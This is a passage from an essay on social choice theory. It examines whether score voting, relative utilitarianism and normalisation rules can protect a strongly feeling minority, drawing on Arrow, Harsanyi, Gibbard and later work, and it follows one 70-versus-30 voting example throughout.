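If scores are only utilities, they no longer offer a way around Arrow's theorem. Multiplying a majority voter's utilities by nine changes none of her preferences, but it raises the gap between her utilities for A and B from one to nine. A rule that makes no interpersonal comparisons must give the same result either way. If the rule must also rank A and B using only people's utilities for those two options, a gap of one counts the same as a gap of nine, and only the direction of each preference matters. Ann and Bob's contradiction then returns. Peitler and Schlag cite Sen (1970), Kalai and Schmeidler (1977) and Hylland (1980), among others, for the result that Arrow's impossibility still holds when people have utilities of this kind.

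Dhillon and Mertens (1999) begin *Relative Utilitarianism* by explaining why strength of preference conflicts with Arrow's independence condition. If we may use only people's preferences, we can tell that one person prefers X to Y more strongly than another prefers Y to X only from how both compare X and Y with other options. In the running example, the 70 put B nine-tenths of the way from C to A. Without C or some other option, we could not call their preference for A over B mild.

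Giving up transitivity also avoids the impossibility, but it doesn't help a strong minority. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) allows intransitive preferences over lotteries and derives a kind of utilitarianism from Arrow's other conditions. But those conditions still rule out differences in how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another when both are certain. The resulting rule follows the majority when it compares such outcomes, so it ranks A above B.

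### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities avoids Arrow's impossibility because it concerns one fixed set of preferences and so needs no condition about what would happen if preferences changed. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, states the theorem as an equivalence. Suppose that each person *i* has a utility function *u*ᵢ over the options and that the moral evaluation has a utility function *v*. The moral evaluation is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is, if and only if there are numbers *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and *b* such that, for every option *x*,

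*v*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + *b*.

If the moral evaluation also prefers whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, we can choose weights that are all positive.

Adding an option E to the running example, with a utility of 9.5 for each of the 70 and 5.5 for each of the 30, shows why the sum is required. Everyone is indifferent between E and a coin toss between A and B, so the two must have the same moral value. Because moral value also obeys the conditions for utility, the coin toss's value is halfway between those of A and B, and E's must be too. Peitler and Schlag's proof generalises this step. Whenever the same formula gives every person's utility for an option from their utilities for other options, it must also give that option's moral value from the moral values of the others. Only a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant always has this property.

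A rule that judges each option by its worst-off person, for example, does not always give E the average of the values of A and B. If we read the utilities as comparable levels, the lowest utility is 1 under A and 9 under B, so E should have a value of 5. But the lowest utility under E is 5.5.

Critics can dispute the claim that a coin toss has a value halfway between its outcomes. If Ann and Bob both need a medicine that only one of them can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to either outright. A moral evaluation that meets the conditions for utility can't rank the toss above both outcomes. Peitler and Schlag describe this conflict as well known and keep the conditions, since they want the group's evaluation to be as rational as its members'. Someone who thinks a fair chance matters in itself has a reason to reject these conditions, which the theorem assumes.

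There is a separate dispute about what the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem measure. Luce and Raiffa warned in 1957 against treating utilities derived from gambles as measures of how much a change improves things for someone. Hosoya compares these utilities with another kind, which represents a person's direct judgements about which of two improvements is larger. Harvey's theorem produces a weighted sum of this second kind, as Harsanyi's does of the first. Hosoya proves that if the assumptions of both theorems hold in the same society, together with some technical conditions, the two kinds of utility must coincide for every person. A defender of Harsanyi may take this to justify treating differences in utility as strength of preference. Hosoya finds the result suspicious, because no axiom seems to connect the two kinds of utility, and concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms is stronger than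 it looks.

Someone who accepts every premise still has to choose the weights. Giving each of the 70 voters four times the weight of each of the 30 makes A win instead of B, just as multiplying the 70 voters' utilities by four did. Equal weights determine the winner only after we choose one of the many possible utility scales for each person.

### Relative utilitarianism and the reversal

Relative utilitarianism uses range normalisation, which rescales each person's utilities so that her worst option gets 0 and her best gets 1. It then adds the results. In the running example this only means dividing every score by 10, because all the voters already use the whole scale. If C is removed and we rescale over the two remaining options, the result reverses.

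| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 70, rescaled over A, B and C | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | |
| Each of the 30, rescaled over A, B and C | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Total | 73 | 93 | 0 | B |
| Each of the 70, rescaled over A and B | 1 | 0 | – | |
| Each of the 30, rescaled over A and B | 0 | 1 | – | |
| Total | 70 | 30 | – | A |

Removing C changes the scores even though nobody's preferences have changed. C was everyone's worst option, so without it the gap between the two remaining options grows from 0.1 to 1 for the majority but only from 0.9 to 1 for the minority. With two options, every voter who isn't indifferent has a gap of exactly 1, so relative utilitarianism becomes majority rule.

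Adding an option that has no chance of winning can have the same effect. Suppose F is as bad as C for the 70 but catastrophic for the 30, with a utility of −80 on their original scale. The range of the 30's utilities grows from 10 units to 90, which shrinks their gap between A and B to 0.1. A now wins by 97 to 93. Someone who wants A and controls which options are on the ballot could therefore add F just to make A win.

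Score voting avoids the reversal only if voters keep the same scores after C drops out. If they stretch their scores to fill the whole scale again, as Smith's honest voters would, A wins by 700 to 300. Score voting may therefore violate in practice the independence condition it satisfies in theory, even if no one exaggerates strategically.

The case for accepting this drawback is that Arrow's own independence condition excludes too much. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, gives an example with two people and three options. One person has utilities of 1 for X and 0 for Y, the other has the reverse, and both have the same utility for Z, somewhere between 0 and 1. Arrow's condition requires the group to rank the three options in the same order whether Z's utility is 0.01 or 0.99. Yet Z seems the worst choice if both people find it nearly as bad as their worst option,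 and the best choice if both find it nearly as good as their favourite. Relative utilitarianism ranks Z this way in both cases, since Z's total is twice its utility while X and Y each total 1.

Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's conditions just enough to allow such differences. They describe their main change as dropping the requirement that the collective ranking ignore changes in the strength of people's preferences. The remaining independence condition requires only that preferences about redundant options not affect how the group ranks the rest. An option is redundant if every person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the other options, as with E and the coin toss between A and B. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with several others.

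### Which options set the scale

Relative utilitarianism needs a set of options over which to rescale, and the reversal shows how much the choice of set matters. Peitler and Schlag derive one version of the rule for the menu and another for all possible options. They begin with an example by Pearce, in which someone must choose between *x* and *y* for five kindergarten children. Four of the children prefer *x*, which gives them 1,001 toys each, to *y*, which gives them 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness and prefers *y*, which cures it. Under *x*, that child dies a long and terrifying death.

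Almost everyone would choose *y*, but the children's rankings of *x* and *y* don't show why. Peitler and Schlag therefore imagine four more options, one for each of the first four children, in which that child dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. Nobody can choose these options, but the children's preferences about them show that the 1,001st toy matters very little. Suppose that losing it costs a child a thousandth of the distance between dying and having all the toys. When each child's scores are rescaled over all six options, *x* totals 4 and *y* nearly 5, but when they are rescaled over *x* and *y* alone, *x* wins by 4 to 1.

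Pearce's case strongly supports using more than the two rankings. It gives weaker support to rescaling, because most of us compare the children's interests directly and don't need the imaginary deaths to see that dying is worse than losing a toy. Adding those deaths as options lets a planner who refuses to make that comparison reach the same verdict, but only because every child faces a similar worst case.

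Options on the menu, unlike those outside it, can affect a decision by changing what the choice expresses. In an example Peitler and Schlag borrow from Sen, a guest may take an apple if there are two in the bowl but leave the last one, although the guest could take an apple or nothing both times. A group's fair share may likewise depend on what else it could have had.

Peitler and Schlag examine how much of Arrow's framework can be kept. They assume that each person's preferences meet the conditions for utility, and they strengthen Arrow's second, third and fourth conditions. The group's evaluation must also meet the conditions for utility, favour whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, and stay the same if two people swap preferences. Their Proposition 1 shows that no rule can meet these requirements and also satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives and menu independence.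 They then weaken the two independence conditions one at a time.

Both weaker conditions use the concept of a comparable option. An option is comparable to a set of others if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set, though the lottery may differ from person to person. In other words, it lies between each person's best and worst options in the set. Every redundant option is comparable, as are many that are not redundant. C is not comparable to A and B, because all 100 voters think it is worse than both.

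Theorem 1 keeps independence of irrelevant alternatives and requires menu independence only when the options removed are comparable to those that remain. The only rule that satisfies these conditions rescales each person's utilities over the menu and adds them. Theorem 2 keeps menu independence and allows preferences over unavailable options to affect the result, unless those options are comparable to the rest. The only rule that satisfies these conditions rescales each person's utilities over all possible options and adds them. In the running example, when C becomes unavailable but remains possible, rescaling over the menu picks A, while rescaling over all possible options still picks B.

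The proof uses Harsanyi's theorem to obtain a weighted sum, then shows that the weights are equal. The second step uses a menu with one option for each person, which is best for her and worst for everyone else. Peitler and Schlag show that the rule must be indifferent between these options because it treats people alike. The total for Ann's option is her weight and the total for Bob's is his, so the weights must be equal. The weakened conditions let us add suitable options of this kind to an ordinary menu and then remove them without changing the result.

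Both theorems assume at least 2*n* + 4 possible options for a group of *n* people. For 100 voters that is 204, not all of which need to be available. With fewer than 201 possible options, other rules also satisfy the axioms, so the three options in the running example would be too few to single out relative utilitarianism.

Peitler and Schlag recommend menu rescaling for bargaining, where options that people would never agree to should not affect what counts as a fair compromise. For public policy they recommend rescaling over all possible options, partly because governments often decide on one proposal at a time. This second recommendation has a good deal in its favour, because menu rescaling amounts to majority rule when each decision is between two options, and a series of such decisions can return to an option already rejected.

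Peitler and Schlag's example of a monopolist shows that rescaling over possible options can also protect a strong minority. The firm charges students $20 and adults $35 or, if the law forbids different prices, charges everyone $30. Economists usually measure consumers' gains in money, and on that measure the single price is better because adults gain $18,750 and students lose $7,500. Peitler and Schlag instead rescale each person's gains over all prices from production cost upwards. The single price then lowers a student's utility from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises an adult's from 0.25 to about 0.33. The students' loss outweighs the adults' gain if students make up more than about 29 per cent of consumers.

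Many moral questions lack the limits found in markets, where production cost sets a natural lower limit on prices and nobody can do worse than buy nothing. If F counts as possible, the 30 voters lose to the 70 even when nobody would ever propose F, so the result depends on which terrible outcomes the planner thinks worth including. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner free to tailor the context could justify almost any choice, so they allow only the menu or the full set of possibilities. That rules out picking a convenient subset, but someone still has to decide what the full set contains.

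Relative utilitarianism also follows from other sets of axioms. Dhillon and Mertens implicitly assume menu independence and derive the version that rescales over all possible options. According to Peitler and Schlag, Dhillon and Mertens's theorem doesn't cover groups in which some people have identical or opposite preferences, which excludes the running example. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) contains a characterisation that holds for any number of people and options. Börgers and Choo (2017) impose axioms on the rates at which a planner would trade one person's rescaled utility for another's, which they infer from the planner's choices.

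All these systems have to construct a common unit from preferences, whereas axioms for score voting start from the numbers on ballots. Gaertner and Xu (2012), Pivato (2014) and Macé (2018) worked on score voting before Zhao. In this approach, removing C changes nothing as long as voters keep their other scores the same. The interpersonal comparison in score voting depends on the meaning of the scale, while in relative utilitarianism it depends on the decision to make everyone's range equal, which is open to challenge from other methods such as equalising variance.

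### When the preferences are moral

In metaethics, ideal-adviser theories hold that moral facts are facts about what people would prefer if they were rational, well informed and impartial. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, asks what the moral facts would be if these idealised advisers disagreed. Michael Smith argues that fully rational people would come to have the same desires, which would leave nothing to aggregate. Adler thinks this is reasonable to believe but equally reasonable to deny, since two advisers may be consistent and fully informed and still start from different values.

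Adler keeps most of Arrow's framework but lets the moral ranking be incomplete, so one option may be neither better than, worse than nor equally as good as another. He requires the rule to treat advisers alike, to respect their unanimous preferences and to compare any two options only by how the advisers rank those two. If the advisers may rank three or more options in any way, the only rule that meets these requirements ranks one option at least as good as another exactly when every adviser does. If the 100 voters are the advisers, A and B are both better than C, but neither A nor B is better than the other, and this would be so even if only one voter disagreed with the rest about A and B.

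Majority rule can still work if some patterns of disagreement can't occur. This is the case, for example, when an odd number of advisers each have a favourite point on a line and prefer options closer to it. Some limits on disagreement are plausible. Adler doubts that any ideal adviser would prefer the torture of 100,000 babies to the torture of ten. But he finds it easier to believe that advisers could disagree in every possible way about whether physical injury, loss of liberty or suffering is worst. He also argues that the same pattern of rankings should produce the same moral ranking whatever the options are about. If he is right, and unlimited disagreement is possible for at least one set of options of each size, the unanimity rule must apply to every set of three or more options.

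One might avoid that conclusion by counting the strength of the advisers' preferences. Adler doubts that moral preferences have any relevant strength. People readily say that curing a man's headaches would make a bigger difference to his life than buying him a larger television, but they don't say that a donation to Oxfam would make a bigger difference to his moral satisfaction than one to Greenpeace. Adler infers that moral goodness is a matter of better and worse, without degrees.

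The examples about satisfaction are persuasive, but the inference goes too far. Most people would say that murder is much worse than theft, and they mean that it is a far more serious wrong, not that it leaves them less satisfied. But degrees within one adviser's view don't tell us how to compare the differences she sees between options with those another adviser sees. Range normalisation would stipulate the comparison, which is hard to defend for moral views because an adviser who sees hardly any difference between the options would count as much as one who regards some of them as atrocities. Advisers who shared a standard of how serious a wrong is could use scores with a fixed meaning, as Zhao's voters do, but people with different moralities may lack such a standard.

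Adler also finds Arrow's independence condition natural in ethics. If a government compares a policy that makes people happier with one that gives them more freedom, it would be odd for the answer to depend on whether it was also considering a health policy. Pearce's case suggests, in reply, that preferences about the health policy may reveal how much an adviser thinks is at stake between the other two policies, even if they make neither of them better or worse. Adler himself offers a less direct reason to give the condition up. Anyone who finds that the unanimity rule leaves too many moral questions unanswered may decide, on reflection, to drop independence. A rule such as the Borda count could then rank A and B using only the advisers' rankings.

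That pressure is greater in an actual vote. Adler treats voting separately from the problem about moral facts, and his unanimity rule can leave A and B unranked. But if the 100 voters have to adopt one of them, they need a rule that chooses even when they disagree.

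## Exaggerated scores and what they do to minorities

The 30 voters in the running example win under score voting because the other 70 honestly score B almost as high as A. But any of the 70 can vote strategically and give B a 0 instead of a 9, and if enough of them do, the minority loses.

### The theorems of Gibbard and Hylland

In 1961 Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured that no reasonable voting rule can prevent strategic voting. Gibbard (1973) proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved it for rankings in 1975. Gibbard's theorem also covers scores, because it applies to any kind of ballot as long as the ballots determine the winner without chance.

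A ballot is dominant for a voter if it serves her at least as well as any other ballot, however everyone else votes. Gibbard proved that if at least three options can win, and every voter has a dominant ballot whatever her preferences, then one voter is a dictator who can make any of those options win on her own.

Score voting has no dictator, so some voters must lack a dominant ballot. Suppose one voter in a four-voter election has the majority's utilities of 10 for A, 9 for B and 0 for C. If the other three give A 20 points in total, B 25 and C none, she can make A win by giving it 10 and scoring B below 5. An honest 9 for B would elect B by 34 to 30. But if the others give A none, B 20 and C 28, A cannot win, and she has to score B above 8 to stop C. No score for B works in both situations, so her best ballot depends on how the others vote.

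The theorem doesn't apply when only two options can win, but this exception doesn't help a strong minority. With only A and B on the ballot, each voter's dominant strategy is to give 10 to her favourite and 0 to the other. If everyone does this, score voting becomes majority rule.

A random dictatorship draws one voter, with probabilities fixed in advance, and adopts her favourite option. Nobody can gain by lying, since a voter's ballot matters only if she is drawn. But the method ignores how strongly voters prefer one option to another. If each of the 100 voters has an equal chance, A wins with probability 70 per cent and B with 30 per cent, and these figures would be the same if the minority's gap were 0.1 instead of 9.

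Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978) extended his analysis to rules that choose a lottery over the options. Aanund Hylland proved the result for rules based on utilities in an unpublished 1980 paper, and *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. Suppose there are at least three options, each voter has a single favourite, and voters judge lotteries by expected utility. If a rule always adopts an option that is everyone's favourite and never gives anyone a reason to misreport her utilities, it must be a random dictatorship, which ignores strength of preference.

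A two-person case shows how a more ambitious rule goes wrong. The rule tosses a coin between Ann's favourite and Bob's, unless both would rather have the third option for certain. Bob's utilities are 0 for X, 0.6 for Y and 1 for Z. If Ann's are 1, 0.6 and 0, a coin toss between X and Z gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so both prefer Y and the rule sensibly picks it.

Now suppose that Ann actually likes Y best, with utilities of 0.5 for X, 1 for Y and 0 for Z. If she reports these honestly, the rule chooses between Y and Z by coin toss, because Bob would never accept X. If she instead reports X as her favourite, with scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, the coin toss would be between X and Z. Bob prefers Y to that, so Ann gets Y for certain. By Hylland's theorem, every rule that departs from random dictatorship to reward strength of preference can be manipulated by some false report of this kind,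 unless it sometimes rejects a unanimous favourite.

Voting rules that give voters no reason to lie can produce poor outcomes. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but all have the same second choice. A random dictatorship never picks that second choice, even if everyone likes it almost as much as their favourite. Dutta and colleagues also show that other rules give voters no reason to lie if any difference between a voter's utilities must be at least some minimum size. But as that minimum shrinks towards zero, any convergent sequence of these rules approaches a random dictatorship.

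The difficulty remains in large electorates. McLennan (2007) considers rules based on rankings and requires only that voters have no reason to lie when they believe everyone else's preferences are independent draws from one distribution. With at least three options, random dictatorship is still the only rule that meets this condition, treats voters alike and never selects an option that everyone likes less than another.

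A voting rule can come closer to making honest scoring the best strategy if it needs to work only in lopsided elections. Suppose that in one election in a thousand, officials ignore the totals and draw a single voter, whose scores decide between a random option and a gamble on her best and worst options. A false score could then get her the outcome she likes less, so she does better by scoring honestly if her chance of changing an ordinary result is small enough by comparison, which it usually isn't in a close election.

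### Why voters avoid the middle of the scale

Gibbard's theorem shows that some voters will sometimes have a reason to misreport their preferences, but it does not show what they will report instead. In a large election under score voting, they do best by giving every option either the top or the bottom score.

1. A ballot affects the result only if two options are almost tied for first place.
2. The chance that a ballot changes the winner from one option to another is proportional to the gap between the scores it gives them. Let *p*(AB) be the chance per point for A and B, and define *p*(AC) and *p*(BC) in the same way.
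3. The expected gain from a ballot is therefore a sum over pairs of options. For each pair, the voter multiplies the gap in her scores by the chance per point and by the difference in her utilities.
4. It follows that every extra point for B has the same value. For one of the 70, that value is 9 × *p*(BC) − *p*(AB), because the point may help B beat C, which she would welcome by nine units, or help B beat A, which would cost her one.
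5. If the value is positive, she should give B all 10 points. If it is negative, she should give B none.

Her honest 9 for B is a best choice only if a tie between B and C is exactly one-ninth as likely as a tie between A and B, and in that case any other score for B would do just as well. By the same reasoning, she should always give A a 10 and C a 0. Each of the 30 should always give B a 10 and C a 0, and should give A a 0 unless a tie between A and C is more than nine times as likely as one between A and B.

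This argument assumes that voters care only about which option wins, that they can estimate the chances of different ties, and that one ballot is too small to change those chances. It also ignores three-way ties and requires that voters can set each option's score independently. Equalising the variance of everyone's scores removes that freedom, and some advocates claim this rewards honesty.

Dhillon and Mertens expected voters to behave this way under relative utilitarianism, except possibly in very small groups. Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, prove that in large elections score voting and approval voting have equivalent equilibria with the same likely winners, however many steps the scale has. Their model assumes that voters share the same beliefs about ties and consider a tie for first place far less likely when it involves an option with a lower expected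 score. In equilibrium, each voter casts the best ballot they can given these beliefs, and the beliefs fit the resulting totals.

The proof treats a middle score as a mixture of extreme ones. Giving B a 9 has the same expected effect as giving it a 10 with 90 per cent probability and a 0 otherwise. The 9 can therefore be a best choice only if the 10 and the 0 are equally good. In that case, voters could replace their middle scores with extreme ones without changing the expected totals.

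Beliefs still matter, because they determine which options get the top score.

| Who exaggerates, and what they expect | Each of the 70 (A, B, C) | Each of the 30 (A, B, C) | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10, 9, 0 | 1, 10, 0 | 730 | 930 | B |
| The 70, expecting A and B to be close | 10, 0, 0 | 1, 10, 0 | 730 | 300 | A |
| Everyone, expecting A and B to be close | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 0 | 700 | 300 | A |
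| Everyone, thinking all ties equally likely | 10, 10, 0 | 0, 10, 0 | 700 | 1,000 | B |

In the last row, voters don't know who is ahead, so the 70 support B to keep C from winning. This cannot last once they see a poll, because nobody gives C any points. The contest is then between A and B, which gives the 70 a strong reason to lower B's score to 0. In Nuñez and Laslier's model, the only equilibrium of the running example is the third row, where A wins.

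In small groups, a voter's best choice can be a middle score. Nuñez and Laslier give an example with seven voters, three options and scores of 0, 1 or 2. Two of the voters have utilities of 0, 6 and 1 for the three options and expect the first and third to be close. If one of them gives the third option a 2, it wins outright and she gets a utility of 1. If she gives it a 0, the first option usually wins and her expected utility is again 1. Giving it a 1 keeps several options tied and raises her expected utility to about 1.11, so this is her only best choice. An earlier paper, *Overstating*, reports that even in small electorates, offering more grades makes no significant difference to which options can win.

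### How a majority takes the decision back

In the second row of the table, the 70 report 10 for A and 0 for both B and C, and A wins by 730 to 300 although the minority's ballots haven't changed. Score voting therefore protects a strong minority only while enough of the majority are honest, badly informed or indifferent.

A can win even if most of the majority votes honestly. Honest ballots put B ahead by 200 points, and each majority voter who lowers B from 9 to 0 cuts that lead by nine, so A wins once 23 of the 70 exaggerate. The 30 minority voters can do little in response because they already use nearly the whole scale. If they all lower A from 1 to 0, B's lead grows by only 30 points, and A then needs 26 exaggerators instead of 23.

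Exaggeration can also help a minority that doesn't feel strongly. Suppose the 70 majority voters score A at 10 and B at 7, while the 30 minority voters score B at 10 and A at 6. If everyone is honest, A wins by 880 to 790. If the 30 lower A to 0 while the 70 stay honest, B wins by 790 to 700. The majority loses because only the minority exaggerated, and the minority's ballots now look like those of people with a great deal at stake.

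Defenders of score voting reply that a majority which doesn't exaggerate shows how little it cares. *Score Voting, Approval Voting, and Majority Rule*, an undated page from the Center for Election Science, an advocacy group, argues that members of a majority can always give the top score to their favourite alone, so they lose to an exaggerating minority only if they are "virtually indifferent about who wins". On this view, the 70 have consented to B and can withdraw that consent at the next election.

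The reply would be convincing if people with small gaps had much less reason to exaggerate than people with large ones. For a voter who gives her favourite a 10 and its rival 10 − *g*, lowering the rival to 0 widens the gap between her scores by 10 − *g* points. If *p* is the chance per point of changing the winner, her expected gain in utility is

*p* × *g* × (10 − *g*).

The gain is 9*p* both for one of the 70, whose *g* is 1, and for one of the 30, whose *g* is 9, because the minority voter cares more about the result but has less room to exaggerate. The gain is largest, at 25*p*, for someone with a gap of five. It falls to about *p* when the gap is 0.1, so the reply works for a majority that is almost indifferent between the two options, but not for the 70, each of whom stands to gain as much from exaggerating as each of the 30.

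In a large election *p* is tiny, so a slight dislike of misreporting may keep either group honest. Voters may also not know that A and B are the front-runners, or may wrongly believe that C has a chance. If the majority scores honestly for any of these reasons, that doesn't show it has consented to lose. This is even clearer in moral votes, where a voter who thinks honesty matters may refuse to exaggerate even when she thinks a serious wrong is at stake.

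### When the result can be an average

Exaggeration harms minorities less when a group can divide what it is deciding about. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) studies votes on a single number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a school budget that goes to one of two kinds of school. Each voter names a number and the group adopts the average. Some tax systems work like this. French companies must pay a training tax but can choose which institution receives it, and Ontario households can direct their property taxes to either the public or the separate school board.

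Voters again exaggerate, naming 1 if they want a higher number than the expected result and 0 if they want a lower one. If four voters prefer shares of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the first two name 1, the others name 0, and the result is 0.5. Only a voter whose preferred share is exactly the result may have a reason to name something in between. Renault and Trannoy prove that the result is unique when everyone votes this way.

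The minority still gains in many cases. Suppose 70 voters want to spend a tenth of the budget on the second kind of school and 30 want to spend nine-tenths. Majority rule adopts the median voter's preferred share, 0.1. Under average voting, the 70 name 0 and the 30 name 1, so the share is 0.3. Renault and Trannoy show that a minority that wants a higher number than the median voter always benefits if its share of the votes lies between the majority result and the number its own median member wants. They also argue that satisfying that member reduces support for unrest or secession, which is the concern about stability that Kendall and Carey found in Dahl.

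Other minorities do worse under average voting than under majority rule. If 20 voters want a share of 1, 40 want 0.7 and 40 want 0.1, majority rule gives 0.7. With average voting, the 60 who want at least 0.7 name 1 and the other 40 name 0, so the share falls to 0.6 and the 20 are worse off. When all votes have equal weight, the average is never further from one-half than the majority result, which is bad for a minority that wants an extreme result if the majority already leans its way. If votes are weighted by taxes paid, a poor minority may also do worse than under majority rule.

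Average voting protects minorities according to their numbers, not how strongly they feel. A voter who prefers 0.9 to 0.3 names 1 whether that preference is mild or desperate. Average voting also doesn't help when the options are indivisible, as when a group has to choose either A or B.

### How people score in practice

Many people in field experiments use the middle of the scale, although the theory predicts that voters will ignore it. The economist Antoinette Baujard and her co-authors tested score voting, which they call evaluative voting, at French polling stations during the first round of the 2012 presidential election. More than 2,000 volunteers rated the real candidates on experimental ballots after casting their official votes. Some ballots used only 0 and 1, while others ran from −1 to 1, from 0 to 2 or from 0 to 20.

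Results from the different scales did not match even after the researchers allowed for the scales' different lengths, and participants seemed to attach a distinct meaning to negative grades. The number of steps would have made no difference if everyone had used only the ends of each scale. Participants in this and earlier French experiments often said they liked being able to express finer opinions. But the experimental ballots could not affect who became president, so the experiments show only that people will give honest-looking middle scores when they have nothing to gain by exaggerating.

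In a laboratory experiment, Van der Straeten, Laslier, Sauger and Blais (2010) gave each participant a position on a line with five candidates and paid her more the closer the winner was to that position. Most groups had 21 members. Under approval voting, a model of voters who maximise their expected payment predicted individual ballots very well, though it did poorly for two-round elections. People therefore respond to candidates' chances of winning when the calculation is easy enough. However, approval ballots have no middle scores, so the experiment could not test whether paid voters would stop using them.

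### Simulations with honest and strategic voters

Simulations can measure how much exaggeration costs. Their usual yardstick is social utility efficiency, which compares a rule's average result with that of the best option and that of an option picked at random:

efficiency = (utility of the winner − utility of a random option) / (utility of the best option − utility of a random option).

Researchers average each of these utilities over many simulated elections, but the formula also works for a single election. In the running example, A's total is 730, B's is 930 and the third option's is 0, so an option chosen at random has an expected total of about 553. Efficiency is 100 per cent when B wins and about 47 per cent when the 70 exaggerate and A wins.

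Smith simulated elections with 20 voters, five options and random utilities. His figures correspond to an efficiency of about 97 per cent for score voting when voters are honest and 85 per cent when they all exaggerate. The lower figure is close to the 86 per cent he found for honest approval voting, as one would expect if exaggeration turns score voting into approval voting. Exaggeration did more harm to plurality voting in these elections, reducing its efficiency from about 68 per cent to 39 per cent.

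These averages are of little use for judging how strong minorities fare, because random utilities rarely produce one large group with a small gap facing a smaller group with a large gap, which is the case where exaggeration reverses the result. The averages also depend on how researchers measure utility. Robert Weber, who introduced the efficiency measure in 1977, calculated an efficiency of 81.6 per cent for large elections between two options. The figure is below 100 per cent because a majority vote ignores how strongly people feel. Samuel Merrill rescaled each person's utilities before adding them. With two options, the majority's choice then has the highest total, as in relative utilitarianism, so every rule scores 100 per cent in his work.

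In 2017 Jameson Quinn simulated more realistic electorates, with voters in clusters of similar opinion, and found that the best rule depended on the scenario. The top performers were score voting, ranked pairs (which builds a ranking from majority votes between pairs of options) and STAR voting. Under STAR, voters score the options, and the two with the highest totals go to an automatic runoff, which the option preferred by more voters wins. The runoff gives voters less reason to exaggerate, because even a one-point gap between the finalists counts as a full vote. But the majority decides the runoff, so in the running example A beats B by 70 votes to 30 even when everyone scores honestly.

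## Putting every voter on the same scale

Normalisation sets the unit of each person's utilities by applying the same rule to everyone. The best-known rule is range normalisation, which relative utilitarianism uses. There are several others, and the rules differ in how much weight they give a minority with strong preferences.

### Six rules

Each rule subtracts one number from all of a voter's utilities and divides the results by another. Only the divisor affects which option wins. In the formulas, *u*(*x*) is the voter's utility for option *x*, and the maximum, minimum, mean and median are taken over her utilities for all the options.

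| Rule | Rescaled utility of option *x* |
|---|---|
| Range | (*u*(*x*) − min) / (max − min) |
| Fixed sum | (*u*(*x*) − min) / (sum of *u*(*y*) − min over all options *y*) |
| Mean to maximum | (*u*(*x*) − mean) / (max − mean) |
| Variance | (*u*(*x*) − mean) / *σ*, where *σ*² is the average of (*u*(*y*) − mean)² |
| Absolute deviation from the median | (*u*(*x*) − median) / (average distance of a utility from the median) |
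| Mean absolute difference | (*u*(*x*) − mean) / (average distance between the utilities of two options) |

The symbol *σ* stands for the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The philosophers MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare these rules in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) and argue for variance normalisation. They also introduced the last three rules. The fixed-sum rule comes from Amartya Sen and the mean-to-maximum rule from the philosopher Andrew Sepielli. Each mentioned his rule only to show that range normalisation was arbitrary.

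In the running example, the 70 majority voters have utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for A, B and C, and the 30 minority voters have 1, 10 and 0. Variance normalisation divides these by each voter's standard deviation, which is about 4.5 in both groups. The majority's gap between A and B becomes 1 / 4.5, or 0.22, and the minority's becomes 9 / 4.5, or 2. The last column gives the share of voters that a minority must exceed to win, calculated with the earlier formula.

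| Rule | Majority's gap | Minority's gap | Share the minority must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10% |
| Variance | 0.22 | 2.00 | 10% |
| Absolute deviation from the median | 0.30 | 2.70 | 10% |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.15 | 1.35 | 10% |
| Mean to maximum | 0.27 | 1.42 | 16% |
| Fixed sum | 0.05 | 0.82 | 6% |

B wins under all six rules. Four of them agree exactly, because the two groups' preferences are mirror images. Each majority voter has two good options and one bad one, while each minority voter has one good option and two bad ones, with the same distances between good and bad. MacAskill and colleagues think equal treatment requires putting mirror-image preferences on the same scale, so they reject the fixed-sum and mean-to-maximum rules.

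Leicht (2023) defends the fixed-sum rule against this objection in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*. He argues that if exactly one option will be chosen, someone who wants one particular option should have more say about it than someone who would be content with several. That may describe the two groups fairly, but the raw gaps of 1 and 9 already reflect this difference. The fixed-sum rule counts it again by shrinking the majority's gap because the majority also likes B.

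### One decision or all decisions

Like relative utilitarianism, the other rules each have a narrow version, which rescales over the current menu, and a broad version, which covers all the decisions the group might face. MacAskill and colleagues show that any narrow version can produce cycles. Their example uses three moral theories, but it works equally well with 100 voters.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
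| Utility for each of 40 voters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Utility for each of 30 voters | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for each of the other 30 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With only two options, all six rules become majority rule, just as relative utilitarianism does. Y beats X by 70 votes to 30, Z beats Y by 70 to 30, and X beats Z by 60 to 40, so the group would exchange X for Y, Y for Z and Z for X. If the group instead calculates the divisors once, over all three options, every voter has the same range and the same variance, and the totals are 90 for X, 100 for Y and 110 for Z. Z then beats either of the others, even when only two options are on the ballot.

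MacAskill and colleagues also prefer the broad version because some decisions matter more than others. Whether to tell a lie may be a trivial question for a utilitarian but a grave one for a follower of Kant. Narrow normalisation gives both views the same spread of scores in every decision, just as it would for a resident who barely cares about a bus route and one who depends on it.

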